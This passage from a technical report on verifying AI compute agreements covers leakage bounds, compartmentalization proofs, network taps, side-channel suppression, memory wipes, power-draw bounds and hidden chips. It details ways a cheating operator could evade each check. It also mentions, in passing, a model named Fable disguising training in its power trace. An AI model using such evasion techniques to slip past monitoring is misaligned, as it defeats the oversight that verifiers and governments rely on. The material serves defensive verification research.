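Tolerance for rounding causes a larger leak on the same service. The answers total about 400 gigabytes a day, and a cheater who used the full 0.5% that the statistical check allows would send two gigabytes every day without failing it. More sampling wouldn't help, since the hidden data is within the limits that the verifier accepts. Exact repetition would remove this continuing leak and leave only the 125 megabytes.

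Sampling works best against a prover who badly wants to avoid being caught. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, such a prover will comply as long as the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 800 million false answers, so the verifier would almost certainly detect the theft. A prover who wants to send a single short secret only once faces a detection risk of about 1 in 104,000 and might accept it.

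The verifier also has to decide what a failed check means. Across 3,200 answers of 600 tokens a day, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag up to about 190 tokens. An answer made entirely of hidden data would stand out because most of its tokens would fail, but an isolated failure could come from a software bug or a cosmic ray. The same paper warns that a treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, and that cheaters would exploit a verifier who excused them all. It recommends that the parties test the system for common errors in advance and agree on steps for investigating the rest.

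### What the prover must not be free to choose

All these figures assume that the verifier has captured every message and that its commitments are sound, meaning that nobody can find a different record with the same fingerprint. Standard cryptography provides these fingerprints, but complete capture is harder. A leakage bound is as vulnerable to an unlisted cable as a bandwidth cap is.

The prover can hide data in any value it sets freely. If it picks the seed, it can try many seeds and keep one whose honest answer conveys the message. Encryption raises a similar problem because it needs fresh random keys. A prover that chose 256 random bits for every 600-token answer could convey up to 2.7% as much data as the tokens themselves, several times the limit from the experiment. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating keys through a coin-flip protocol, in which both sides contribute to each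 random number so that neither can control the result. The same method would work for seeds. Precise timestamps, chip temperatures and fan speeds are also unpredictable, so the rules would have to limit how much of this data leaves the facility.

A verifier can't constrain incoming text in the same way, because customers and developers may type whatever they like. Cankaya and colleagues leave open the problem of hidden messages in prompts. A leakage bound therefore restricts what leaves a facility much more than what enters it, so it gives little protection against someone sending in new weights.

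The parties also have to agree on the reference computation that is supposed to explain the outputs. Karvonen and colleagues define it by the model's design and weights, the precision of its numbers, the sampling settings and the seed. The prover has to commit to all of these in advance. Otherwise, it could write a program that reproduces the data it wanted to send, and that data would count as fully explained.

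Unlike a bandwidth cap, a leakage bound requires someone to run the prover's actual model and software on a sample of real requests, although the verifier doesn't have to see either. A verifier who can't see the program learns only that it reproduces the output. Training software can be as repeatable as inference software, so if the prover declared a training step as its computation, the resulting gradient would contain no unexplained information.

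## Bounding the input, output and computation of each task

A verifier who can't read the prover's program can't inspect it to see whether the declared computation is a training step. The verifier instead needs a feature of the work that is visible from outside and that training either always has or never has.

Scher and Thiergart think job size is unlikely to work between states as a test for large training runs. Such runs occupy thousands of chips for days, but each side's chips effectively have one customer, who can cut a large job into small, innocent-looking ones. They also doubt that traffic patterns inside a server would reveal much. Another method they consider is to obstruct the backward pass by letting data flow only from the chips with a model's early layers to those with its later layers. This would probably need custom networking equipment, and they are unsure how easily a cheater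 could get around it.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an overview of six workshop papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a classifier that recognises training by signs such as memory use and power consumption. But the AI model Fable has trained a small neural network while making a graph of the chip's power consumption trace the outline of a reclining man.

*notes on software based compute usage verification* tries a stricter definition. The prover may run only the agreed computation and anything in a narrow permitted class, and the verifier must catch anything else with at least 99% probability. This is too strict because a chip running a language model also computes the results of its middle layers, which nobody asked for but which do no harm. The note lists finding a better property as an open problem.

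Daniel Reuter, a research affiliate at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and colleagues proposed one in 2026. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, they argue that inference naturally has a property they call compartmentalization and that frontier training necessarily lacks it.

### What each output may depend on

The definition starts from a frozen state, S, which is a copy of the model's weights and software that the prover fixes in advance with a commitment. A facility's work is compartmentalized if all its traffic divides into pairs, each with an input x and an output y, such that for every pair:

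y = P(S, x)

size of x ≤ a

size of y ≤ b

operations needed to compute y ≤ c

P is the program stored in the frozen state, and a, b and c are limits the parties agree on. In a customer's chat, for example, x is the text the customer sent and y is the model's answers. A second customer's chat forms another pair, independent of the first.

The limits apply to everything an output depends on, however the operator schedules the work. Splitting a large job into small ones therefore doesn't help a cheater unless each piece can start from the frozen state.

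A facility can prove the property with a version of the commit, challenge and recompute procedure, using taps at the edge of each pod. The steps specific to this version are:

1. The prover commits to the frozen state as well as the traffic.
2. The prover divides the recorded traffic into pairs. The verifier checks that the pairs cover every output and that none exceeds the size limits.
3. For each pair that the verifier challenges, the prover loads the frozen state and the recorded input onto an otherwise empty machine, which has only enough time to perform c operations.
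4. The verifier checks that the fingerprints of the frozen state, the input and the new output match the recorded ones.

The replay machine can belong to the prover, so the weights and the customers' text never have to leave the prover's control. The verifier sees only sizes, times and fingerprints. But the verifier needs to know that the machine was empty and how fast it can compute, since a prover could otherwise keep a secretly trained model on it. Both sides also have to trust the device that computes the fingerprints.

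If both states were willing to run the same known model, they would not need most of these measures. *notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests putting all the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would jointly set up each chip. Compartmentalization is more useful when each side wants to run its own models and keep them secret.

If the taps are only at the outer wall, all the pods in a building could train a model together, and the check would apply only when someone tried to send the model out. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limitation for their gateway, which they say prevents the export of results from covert workloads but doesn't directly prevent the workloads themselves. If there are taps around each pod, a gradient sent from one pod to another is an output of the first and an input to the second, so it has to be accounted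 for at both.

### Why a training run doesn't divide into small tasks

A request of a million tokens is about two megabytes. One of the authors of the proposal compares this with a training run on a trillion tokens, which is 30 to 100 times smaller than a modern pretraining run. If the prover declared the whole run as one task, its input would be a million times too large. Training takes about six operations per weight per token and reading takes about two, so for a model with N active weights, the computation would exceed the allowance by a factor of about:

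(6 × N × 10¹²) ÷ (2 × N × 10⁶) = 3 million

The cheater might respond by declaring each training step as a separate task. A step that uses a million tokens of text has an input of the right size and takes only about three times as much computation as the request. The first step can start from the frozen weights, but the second starts from the weights that the first produced. Those weights aren't in the frozen state, so they have to be part of the input, along with the running averages that most training methods keep for every weight.

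For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, this training state would be about 10 to 20 terabytes. That agrees with Lucid Computing's range of 8 to 16 bytes per weight if the model has a little over a trillion weights.

| Declared task | Input | Input compared with the request | Computation compared with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request of a million tokens | 2 megabytes | 1 | 1 |
| Whole run of a trillion tokens | 2 terabytes | 1 million | About 3 million |
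| One later step on a million tokens | 10–20 terabytes | 5–10 million | About 3 |

A cheater could leave out the training state and rebuild it from the frozen weights by repeating all the earlier steps. The input would then have to include all the text used so far, and after 1,000 steps, both the input and the computation would be about 1,000 times larger than for a single step.

These margins leave room for more generous limits. By Lucid's highest estimate for prompts full of images, a million tokens could require an input limit of 150 megabytes. A training state of 10 terabytes would still be nearly 70,000 times that limit.

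Compressing the state helps the cheater, but published methods don't shrink it enough to fit the two-megabyte limit. Based on Covenant-72B's figures, the compressed update for a trillion-weight model would be 27 gigabytes, more than 13,000 times the limit. That update also covers only one round of training. Changes accumulated over many rounds affect more of the weights, so their total is harder to compress.

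### Small changes and combined updates

Many tasks could each compute a gradient from the frozen weights on different text and send it to chips outside the verifier's view, which would average the gradients. The per-output size limit does little to stop this, because the cheater could split a 27-gigabyte update into about 13,500 outputs and pair each one with a copy of the same text. Every piece would replay correctly, even though the pod had computed the update only once. A bandwidth cap would slow the transfer.

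But averaging a million such gradients still produces only one of the thousands of steps needed to train a strong model, because they are all computed from the same weights. The next step requires the updated weights. Low-communication training would let each task take a few small steps before returning its result, but the next round would still require the updated weights.

A more promising attack is to train something small enough to carry in every input. Two megabytes can hold a million numbers at two bytes each. That is far too few for a frontier model, but it may be enough for an adapter, a small set of trained numbers that modifies a larger frozen model, as in LoRA. DeepSeek-R1 represents each token inside the model with 7,168 numbers. The smallest LoRA adapter for one square matrix of that width in each layer would take up:

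61 layers × 2 × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 1.7 megabytes

Each task could take in the current adapter and some text, and send out a gradient for the adapter alone. Thousands of pods could do this at once and repeat it indefinitely without breaking the size limits. The final model would differ from the frozen one only by what fits in 1.7 megabytes, which rules out pretraining a new model this way but might allow useful fine-tuning. A lower limit for most tasks would help. The typical OpenRouter request and its answer total only about 12 kilobytes, so the parties could reserve the two-megabyte allowance for a small quota of long requests.

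Reuter and colleagues argue that a facility doing a frontier training run couldn't pass their protocols, even if it used training algorithms designed to defeat them. This is a strong claim, because some large changes to a model have very short descriptions. In training methods called evolution strategies, the trainer changes all the weights by random amounts, scores the altered model, and then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. Anyone with the random seeds can regenerate those changes, and so needs only the list of scores to reconstruct the current weights.

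Here the computation limit is the main obstacle. For the six-trillion-weight model in Lucid's example, a million-token request takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Regenerating one random change to every weight and adding it takes at least 1.2 × 10¹³ operations, so a single task could apply at most about 67,000 such changes, even if it did nothing else. Their scores would take up less than 300 kilobytes. That many changes might be enough for some fine-tuning, but it seems far too few to pretrain a frontier model, because each score contains very little information about how to adjust six trillion weights.

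Reinforcement learning is harder to exclude, since generating a model's attempts at tasks is ordinary inference and passes the test. Compartmentalization prevents pods from using regularly updated weights, whereas a bandwidth cap only delays the updates. Attempts would have to come from the frozen model, perhaps with a small adapter, and would become less useful as the model being trained elsewhere diverged from it, though they could still be valuable. *notes on software based compute usage verification* raises the possibility that large amounts of permitted inference could produce very good training data for a more capable model, and then sets it aside. Every output in such a dataset would be fully compartmentalized.

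### Who approves the frozen state

The carried-state argument fails if the prover can replace the frozen state at any time. The prover could finish a training step, commit to the new weights and declare the next step as a small task that starts from them. The commitment proves that the weights stayed the same during a given period, but it doesn't prove where they came from.

Under a pause on training, both sides could register fingerprints of all their existing models on the first day and run only those models. Neither would have to show the other its weights. The parties could still make small corrections to the software by treating a patch of a few kilobytes as an input to the frozen state.

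New weights are harder to handle. If the agreement let the prover replace the weights once a day without any check on their origin, 2,000 rounds of training would take about five and a half years. With hourly replacements, they would take 12 weeks. A verifier who wants to allow new models therefore needs other evidence about how the prover made them.

The prover could also put a large body of training text in the frozen state. A task could then use that text without counting it as input, and only the computation limit would restrict training from scratch. With the 8 × 10¹⁷ operations in Lucid's example and the old rule of 20 training tokens per weight, one task could train a model of about 80 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, but a facility could run many such experiments. Restricting the frozen state to weights and serving software would make these experiments harder,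 but a verifier who sees only a fingerprint of the state can't tell what it contains.

### Dividing the traffic into pairs

The parties could divide the traffic by a fixed period, such as a day, or by a rule agreed in advance, such as a marker between conversations. They could also let the prover choose the pairs afterwards, which is the most flexible option and the easiest to abuse. For example, if a pod sent out a stolen document at noon, an accomplice could send it back at one o'clock with a request to repeat it. The prover could then pair the noon output with the later request, and the pair would replay perfectly. A rule that matches each answer to earlier messages in the same conversation would prevent this.

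Very small pairs cause a different problem, because they need a much looser input limit. If each pair covered only one new token, its input would have to include the KV cache for the whole conversation so far, which for DeepSeek-R1 is about 70 gigabytes after a million tokens. An input limit that allowed this would be 35,000 times the limit for plain text, and a 10-terabyte training state would be only about 140 times larger than it. Treating the whole conversation as one pair avoids the problem, because the replay machine can rebuild the cache from the text. A whole day's traffic on a busy service, however, would be far too large for one pair.

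Operators would have to make some changes to fit this pattern. For an AI agent that works for days, the recorded input would have to include its relevant history and the results of any web searches or programs it had used. The frozen state would have to include customers' fine-tuned models unless their adapters were small enough to send with each request. Lucid Computing also warns that developers may have to redesign models and the software around them, because programs that handle events in an unpredictable order can fail an honest replay.

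## Closing the other exits: side channels, stored data and spare computing capacity

A facility could replay every recorded task correctly and still be training a forbidden model, if the results left by a route that the taps didn't cover. Every bound depends on the completeness premise, which can fail in other ways besides an unlisted cable. Signals can pass through walls and water pipes. A rack can store the results of forbidden work until there is a way to send them out. Chips can do undeclared work in the time that their declared work leaves free, and a state may own chips in undeclared buildings.

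### Network taps that neither side has to trust

A tap reads the prover's traffic on the verifier's behalf, so both sides have reason to be wary of it. It might pass the prover's secrets to the verifier or ignore data that the prover wants to hide. A chip that both governments trusted would solve this, but it is hard to prove to a hostile state that a chip does only what it should. Cankaya and colleagues cite a review that found no single inspection method sufficient against a highly capable attacker, who can build the tampering into the silicon, where software updates cannot remove it.

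Their own design, the Secure Gateway Device, uses several processors. Each needs the trust of only one side, because the other side can watch everything it sends. Outgoing traffic goes through these steps:

1. An active warden, a device that rewrites traffic as it passes, replaces the parts of each packet's header that a sender can normally choose. The new values come from a coin-flip protocol, so neither side can hide a message in them.
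2. The warden holds the packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes any message in the gaps between them.
3. The verifier's processor computes a fingerprint of the packets' contents and sends it to the verifier along a separate optical fibre.
4. A passive splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of the signal. The prover computes the same fingerprints from its own records and confirms that nothing else went out.
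5. A timing device under the prover's control spaces the fingerprints evenly, in case the verifier's processor tries to signal through delays. The verifier has its own splitter after this device, to check that the fingerprints are unchanged.

A passive splitter is a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two, and it has no processor to hack. Combined with an optical isolator, which passes light in only one direction, it lets one side observe a link without being able to alter its traffic. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies the same principle to an entire verification system, in which both sides need to trust only simple analogue parts they can inspect.

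Even a fingerprint can reveal the text it covers if that text is too short. If each fingerprint covered a single token, the verifier could compute fingerprints for all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one fast Bitcoin-mining chip could identify ordinary phrases of up to six tokens within a month. They recommend covering at least ten tokens with each fingerprint, or simply fingerprinting a hundred packets at a time.

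The prover controls all the facility's connections, so it could convey a great deal through the order in which packets from different connections leave. To prevent this, the warden has to fix that order and the number of packets each connection sends in each interval. The warden can't remove every covert channel, though. The prover could fake a hardware fault partway through an answer and convey a few bits through its choice of where to stop. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would normally have about 96 faults a day, and that many faults could carry only about a kilobit in total, far less than the randomness in the model's answers could.

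Nobody has built the device yet. Its designers ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. But much of the hardware already exists for other purposes. For example, the German stock exchange uses dozens of reprogrammable taps to record trades with precise timestamps, in a business where some traders try to hide what they do.

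### What taps cost, and where they don't work

Outward links are cheap to tap because they carry so little. Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send customers about 600 gigabits a second. Even with a hundred times as much traffic, the taps would need only about 150 reprogrammable chips and 300 optical transceivers:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

The data centre used for comparison, xAI's Colossus 1, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add a little under 0.01% to the cost. This estimate covers only materials, not the engineers who would design the taps or the guards who would protect them.

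Taps on the internal links between groups of chips would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's total cost, depending on how far down the network they went. Taps on the links to storage would cost 0.3% to 0.5%, and would show when chips loaded a model or saved a checkpoint. Traffic between chips is too heavy to record in full, so the verifier would have to take random samples. Some data centres use a type of fibre unsuitable for passive splitters, so they would need new transceivers first.

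Splitters don't work on copper cables, which carry most of the traffic inside a modern rack. Tapping copper would require network chip makers to modify their products, and Cankaya expects this to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Racks with internal copper links are also getting bigger. At the extreme, Google can connect more than 9,000 of its TPU chips in a single pod. If the taps were only between pods of that size, an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod without crossing a tap. A bandwidth cap has the same weakness, so the operator has to divide such a machine into much smaller groups of chips before either method can work.

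### Signals that bypass the cables

A side channel is a physical path, such as radio or vibration, by which information can leave outside the declared links. Some are fast enough to defeat a cap. Researchers have used the radio emissions of ordinary memory chips to send 100 kilobits a second through a concrete wall, about an eighth of the lowest cap anyone has proposed for a rack. Others have used purpose-built ultrasonic equipment to send 17 megabits a second through six centimetres of steel, roughly twice the limit of one megabyte (eight megabits) a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested.

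These results come from MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which examines how cheaply a verifier could block such paths in a building that the prover owns. It assumes a "covert adversary", meaning a prover that has accepted monitoring but will exploit any gap where it sees little risk of detection. This assumption helps the verifier because a single detection exposes the cheater, whereas in ordinary computer security the defender may lose a secret through a single mistake.

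The aim is to slow the leaks rather than eliminate them. By the Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result of information theory, the most that any channel can carry is:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the available frequency range, S is the signal strength and N is the noise strength. A verifier can reduce S with metal walls and filters, and increase N by jamming. For example, to limit a one-gigahertz band to one kilobit per second, the verifier has to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

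The verifier can still detect a cheater's signal despite the jamming, because it generates the noise and can subtract it from its own sensor readings. It can also pause the jammer at unpredictable moments and listen. A cheater then has to transmit very faintly to avoid detection, which reduces S further.

| Path | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Radio and light through the air | Metal enclosure around the pod, metal sheets between racks, jamming, listening antennas |
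| Hidden optical fibres, or unusual signals in a declared fibre | Inspection, and equipment at the boundary that converts light to an electrical signal and back |
| Power cables | Electrical filters, jamming |
| Sound in the air | Metal enclosure, bends in the air ducts, microphones |
| Vibration in racks and floors | Gaps between racks, vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Cooling pipes and the water in them | Earthing, and a tank where the water falls through open air |
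| People carrying devices in or out | Guards, cameras, searches, unannounced inspections |

MIRI estimates that these measures would limit the leakage to a few kilobits a second. For a group of eight racks priced at about $4 million each, the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. Electrical filters account for much of the uncertainty in the cost, because manufacturers now make them largely by hand.

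At five kilobits a second, a compressed update for a trillion-weight model, about 27 gigabytes, would take 16 months to leave a pod, which is far too slow for training. Weight theft is harder to rule out because leaks from separate pods add up. If 440 pods each leaked five kilobits a second, and the signals also got past the defences around the building, a terabyte would leave in about six weeks. The site's perimeter therefore needs its own limit on leakage, however well the verifier has sealed each pod.

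The estimate of a few kilobits a second is a design target based on a three-week survey of published research. Nobody has built the defences and let a hostile team attack them. The survey includes an invitation for readers to look for channels missing from its list, and its cost figures exclude guards and inspections. Taking apart ten randomly chosen racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy $40 million of equipment. The sample would have a less than 10% chance of including a modified rack if the prover had modified 1% of its racks, and about a 65% chance if it had modified 10%. The survey does not settle whether inspectors or hardware saboteurs would have the advantage.

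### Why a cap works better with memory wipes

A bandwidth cap limits how fast data can enter or leave a rack, but not how much can build up inside. In low-communication training, each rack accumulates weeks of progress in its own copy of the model. If the verifier could periodically make the prover erase everything in the rack and reload the approved model, any forbidden copy would be erased too. To continue training, a cheating prover would have to bring that copy back in through the capped link.

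This is a much greater burden than exchanging updates, because a freshly wiped rack needs the results of every round so far, not only the latest. The table shows how much data can enter a rack between wipes at the limits discussed earlier.

| Limit per rack, per second | Wiped every five minutes | Wiped every hour | Wiped every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes | 30 megabytes | 360 megabytes | 9 gigabytes |
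| 1 megabyte | 300 megabytes | 3.6 gigabytes | 86 gigabytes |
| 10 megabytes | 3 gigabytes | 36 gigabytes | 860 gigabytes |
| 125 megabytes | 38 gigabytes | 450 gigabytes | 11 terabytes |

With a cap of 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte model would never finish loading before the daily wipe. At 125 megabytes a second, it would load early enough to leave most of the day for forbidden work.

Smaller models load faster, so memory must be wiped more often to guard against them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a cheater who splits a model into independent parts of about three gigabytes each, called experts. At 100 kilobytes a second, one expert takes about eight hours to load, so the post recommends wiping memory every few minutes. A cheater would then need experts of only a few megabytes. The post's author knows of no work that has divided a near-frontier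 model so finely without spoiling it, but sees no strong argument that it is impossible.

### Proving that memory is empty

The prover can't simply send the verifier a message confirming the wipe, because software under the prover's control could send the message without wiping anything. A proof of secure erasure avoids the problem by making the prover fill the memory with something else:

1. The verifier sends a short random number, the seed.
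2. The prover's machine uses the seed to calculate a huge set of values, and stores them in every available part of its memory.
3. The verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer.
4. The verifier compares the answers with its own calculations. If they are correct and on time, the machine must have stored the values, which leaves no room for a model.

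The time limit matters because a cheater could keep the model, discard some of the values and recalculate them on request. To make that slow, the values form a network in which each depends on several others:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

L(n) is the value at position n, H is a hash function (a calculation that turns any input into an unpredictable value of fixed length), and p₁ to pₖ are the earlier positions that feed into n. Let q be the number of hashes a cheater can calculate before the time runs out, and γ the smallest number needed to rebuild a missing value. The proof is secure if:

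q < γ

The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun to test this on real machines. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* gives figures for a server processor that calculates 40.9 million hashes a second. With a time limit of one millisecond, q is 40,900, so the engineers set γ at the next power of two, 65,536. Many values in the network are too easy to recalculate and serve only as intermediate steps. In the simplest version, the machine had to calculate about 2,000 values for every one it kept, and filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into smaller blocks, each with its own network, made the process much faster.

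From tests on H200 chips, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. All the trays in a rack would have to be wiped at once, since otherwise the prover could move data from one tray to another and back. Wiping a rack should therefore take no longer than wiping one tray, as long as each tray can do its own calculations.

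Disks are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but slowed to a small fraction of that after about the first 12 gigabytes. Filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. The commonly quoted figure of 24 hours for a full wipe comes from scaling this up to the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system. Nobody has measured the time for a full wipe directly, and writing to several disks at once might shorten it considerably.

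It is also unclear how much data would survive a wipe. In discussion of Plan A, one reader of Amodo's results calculated that a full wipe would leave about 110 terabytes per rack untouched, more than a fifth of the roughly 500 terabytes Amodo gives for a whole rack. samdorey expects less than one gibibyte to be unwipeable. The larger figure seems to include the spare capacity that manufacturers build into disks to replace worn-out areas. A computer can't normally write there, but a prover who rewrote the disks' internal software could use it to hide data. The lower figure is a goal that depends on a stripped-down operating system. In Amodo's demonstration on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, the program wiped a little over 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory.

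The simplest remedy is to keep disks out of the racks and load approved models from monitored storage nearby. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would then take up about 3% of a rack's working time, plus the time to reload the model. An hourly wipe would leave at most 17 minutes of each hour for useful work. For now, wipes look practical as a daily supplement to a tight cap, but they are too slow to stop a cheater who trains small models or adapters.

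The amount left unwiped also has to be tiny. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a rack with 100 chips and 19,200 gigabytes of fast memory, where a one-gigabyte model would take up 0.005% of the memory. If the cheater held back that much, the verifier would need about 60,000 random requests for a 95% chance of hitting it. At a millisecond each, the requests would take about a minute, although the verifier would also have to calculate the right answers.

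### Checking how busy the chips are

Between wipes, the chips may still have time to run undeclared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore lists resource accounting among the mechanisms that should accompany network taps. Resource accounting checks whether the declared work uses up the chips' capacity.

The version in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is called proof of work or proof of memory. The verifier reruns a sample of the declared requests, measures how much computing time or memory they need, and scales this up to estimate the total for all the declared work. It then compares that total with what the chips could have done. The post's target is to account for more than 95% of the computing. A cheater would have less than 5% left, which is about what it might have in secret data centres anyway, so the monitored chips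 would add little.

Reaching 95% is difficult because inference rarely uses a chip's full arithmetic capacity. When a model generates text, the chip spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and often does less than half the arithmetic it could. The operator could use the spare capacity for pointless calculations and prove that the chip had done them, but this might slow down the real work. Accounting for memory looks easier, because any memory the declared model doesn't need could hold random data from the verifier, subject to the same quick challenges as in a wipe. The post's author originally thought both methods had many problems, but later became more confident that proof of memory would work. No one has convincingly demonstrated either method.

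### How much computing can hide in a power reading

An electricity meter on the supply cable offers a separate check on how busy the chips are. Every calculation uses energy, and the meter does not rely on the prover's chips or software. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask how much undeclared work could hide within a given total power draw, rather than what type of work a chip is doing.

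β is the largest amount of hidden computing that the energy reading can't rule out, divided by the most the machine could do in the same period using the number format of its declared work. If β is 0.1, the operator might be secretly using the equivalent of up to a tenth of the machine. β can exceed one because the hidden work might use a simpler number format, which lets a chip do more operations per second. An A100, for example, can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit whole numbers as with the 16-bit numbers common in AI.

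The method assumes that the declared work really took place, which the verifier has to check by other means. The total energy then has three components:

total energy = declared operations × energy for each + hidden operations × energy for each + background energy

The energy for each declared operation depends on the data. Multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. The verifier doesn't know exactly what an honest run would have used, so it has to accept any total up to the highest plausible one. A cheater can run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the difference on hidden work. Two limits apply, one from energy and one from the time left on the chip, and β is the smaller:

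energy limit = [h × (r₁ − r₀) + w] / r

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| h | Share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up | 0.42 in the worst case |
| r₁ − r₀ | Gap between the highest and lowest energy for a declared operation | 1.09 picojoules |
| w | Uncertainty in background power, divided by the chip's top speed | 0.132 picojoules |
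| r | Lowest energy for a hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| γ | How many times faster hidden work can run than declared work (a different quantity from the γ used for memory wipes) | 2 |

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. With these values, both limits come to about the same figure:

(0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16

(1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

If the declared work used more of the machine, other work would be easier to hide in the energy reading but would have less time to run, and β would fall to zero at full use.

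A bound of 1.16 is nearly useless to a verifier. It overstates the danger somewhat, because a single cheating strategy may not be able to exploit every uncertainty at once. To see how much of the danger was real, Kimpson and colleagues compared an honest run on data that takes a lot of energy to process with a cheating run that did the same number of declared operations on data that takes less, and used the saved energy for hidden work. The two runs drew the same total energy, and the cheating run did up to 0.41 of a machine's worth of hidden work. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

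The bound falls as the verifier learns more or assumes more. Each row in the next table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Effect on the calculation | β |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | Starting values | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it under known conditions | Gap for declared operations falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
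| Hidden work costs at least as much as the cheaper of two tested pieces of a language model | Lowest energy for a hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| The chip stays warm and loaded throughout | Uncertainty in background power falls from 41 to 31 watts | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because a chip at a lower speed and voltage uses less energy per operation. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, and without one β stays at about 1. The figure of 0.05 picojoules is also partly a guess. Chips of the same model differed by 2% to 3%, but a verifier with a different type of chip would have a larger error. An error of 0.2 picojoules would raise β from 0.34 to about 0.54.

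The largest proportional drop comes from assuming that useful hidden work takes more energy than the lowest measured figure, 0.51 picojoules. This is reasonable, because that figure was for multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. But the higher figure, 2.53 picojoules, comes from only two configurations of one layer in a small language model, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that it is a minimum. A cheater could look for a way to do useful work with less energy. A weaker assumption is that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, as most training does. That alone would reduce the starting value from 1.16 to 0.66.

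With every assumption in place, the bound comes close to meeting the 5% limit on unexplained computing that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* would allow, but doesn't quite meet it. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from background power, and a trusted sensor that measured it directly would lower β to about 0.03. These figures are for single A100 chips and their built-in energy counters. An external meter for a whole facility would also pick up cooling and power conversion, which would increase the uncertainty. The operator could also choose which chips to use for the hidden work. Power readings are therefore useful in addition to recomputation but would not work well in place of it.

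### Chips that nobody declared

Estimates of how much computing power a state could hide from the verifier range from 0.1% to 5%, and they refer to different things.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% untraced. *Introducing Plan A* explains that large data centres are hard to conceal because of their size and power use, and that sales records from chip companies would show where most of the other chips went. At the optimistic end of the project's 80% confidence interval, 0.1% of the world's computing might stay unmonitored. In one branch of the Plan A story, a covert project has computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million H100-equivalents. The hidden share would shrink over time if all new chips went to monitored sites.

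The 5% is an assumption that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses to work out how a cheater might behave. According to the post, intelligence agencies' estimates of hidden stocks of weapons such as tanks and warheads have had a median error of about 15%. The post says that chips should be easier to count than missiles, but that an outside government probably could not rule out a diversion of 5%.

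Chip smuggling shows how far sales records can fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The Chinese government may know about these chips and could declare them under a treaty. But if the upper estimate is more than five times the lower one after years of American enforcement, a verifier who relied on sales records would struggle to confirm that only 1.5% was missing. The AI Futures Project's figure looks optimistic unless both governments help to find the chips.

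Hidden chips also limit what a tighter bound can achieve. Suppose that a share u of the chips is hidden and works at full speed, while a cap slows training on all the others by a factor of F. The computing power still available for forbidden training, as a share of the original total, is at most:

u + (1 − u) / F

| Hidden share | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 100 | Slowdown of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
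| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.5% | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |

If 5% of the chips are hidden, increasing the slowdown from 100 to 1,000 achieves very little, and the verifier would do better to look for the hidden chips. If only 0.1% are hidden, the same increase cuts the total to less than a fifth. The formula leaves out the reinforcement learning attempts that monitored chips could generate for a hidden site. A cap on training traffic hardly slows this work.

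Even a small hidden share of the world's chips can be a lot of computing power. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, 0.1% would be 200,000. Lucid Computing's reference frontier run uses 440 racks, each roughly equal to 180 H100s, for three months. If the hidden chips were in one place with fast links between them, they could finish the same run in about five weeks. By the time the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, the frontier would presumably have moved well beyond such a run, unless an agreement had stopped it.

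The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. That estimate depends on how quickly training methods improve, because each improvement lets the same hidden chips do more. *Introducing Plan A* warns that ordinary university hardware might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and at that point no agreement could rely on counting chips.

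## Methods that read, rerun or attest the code

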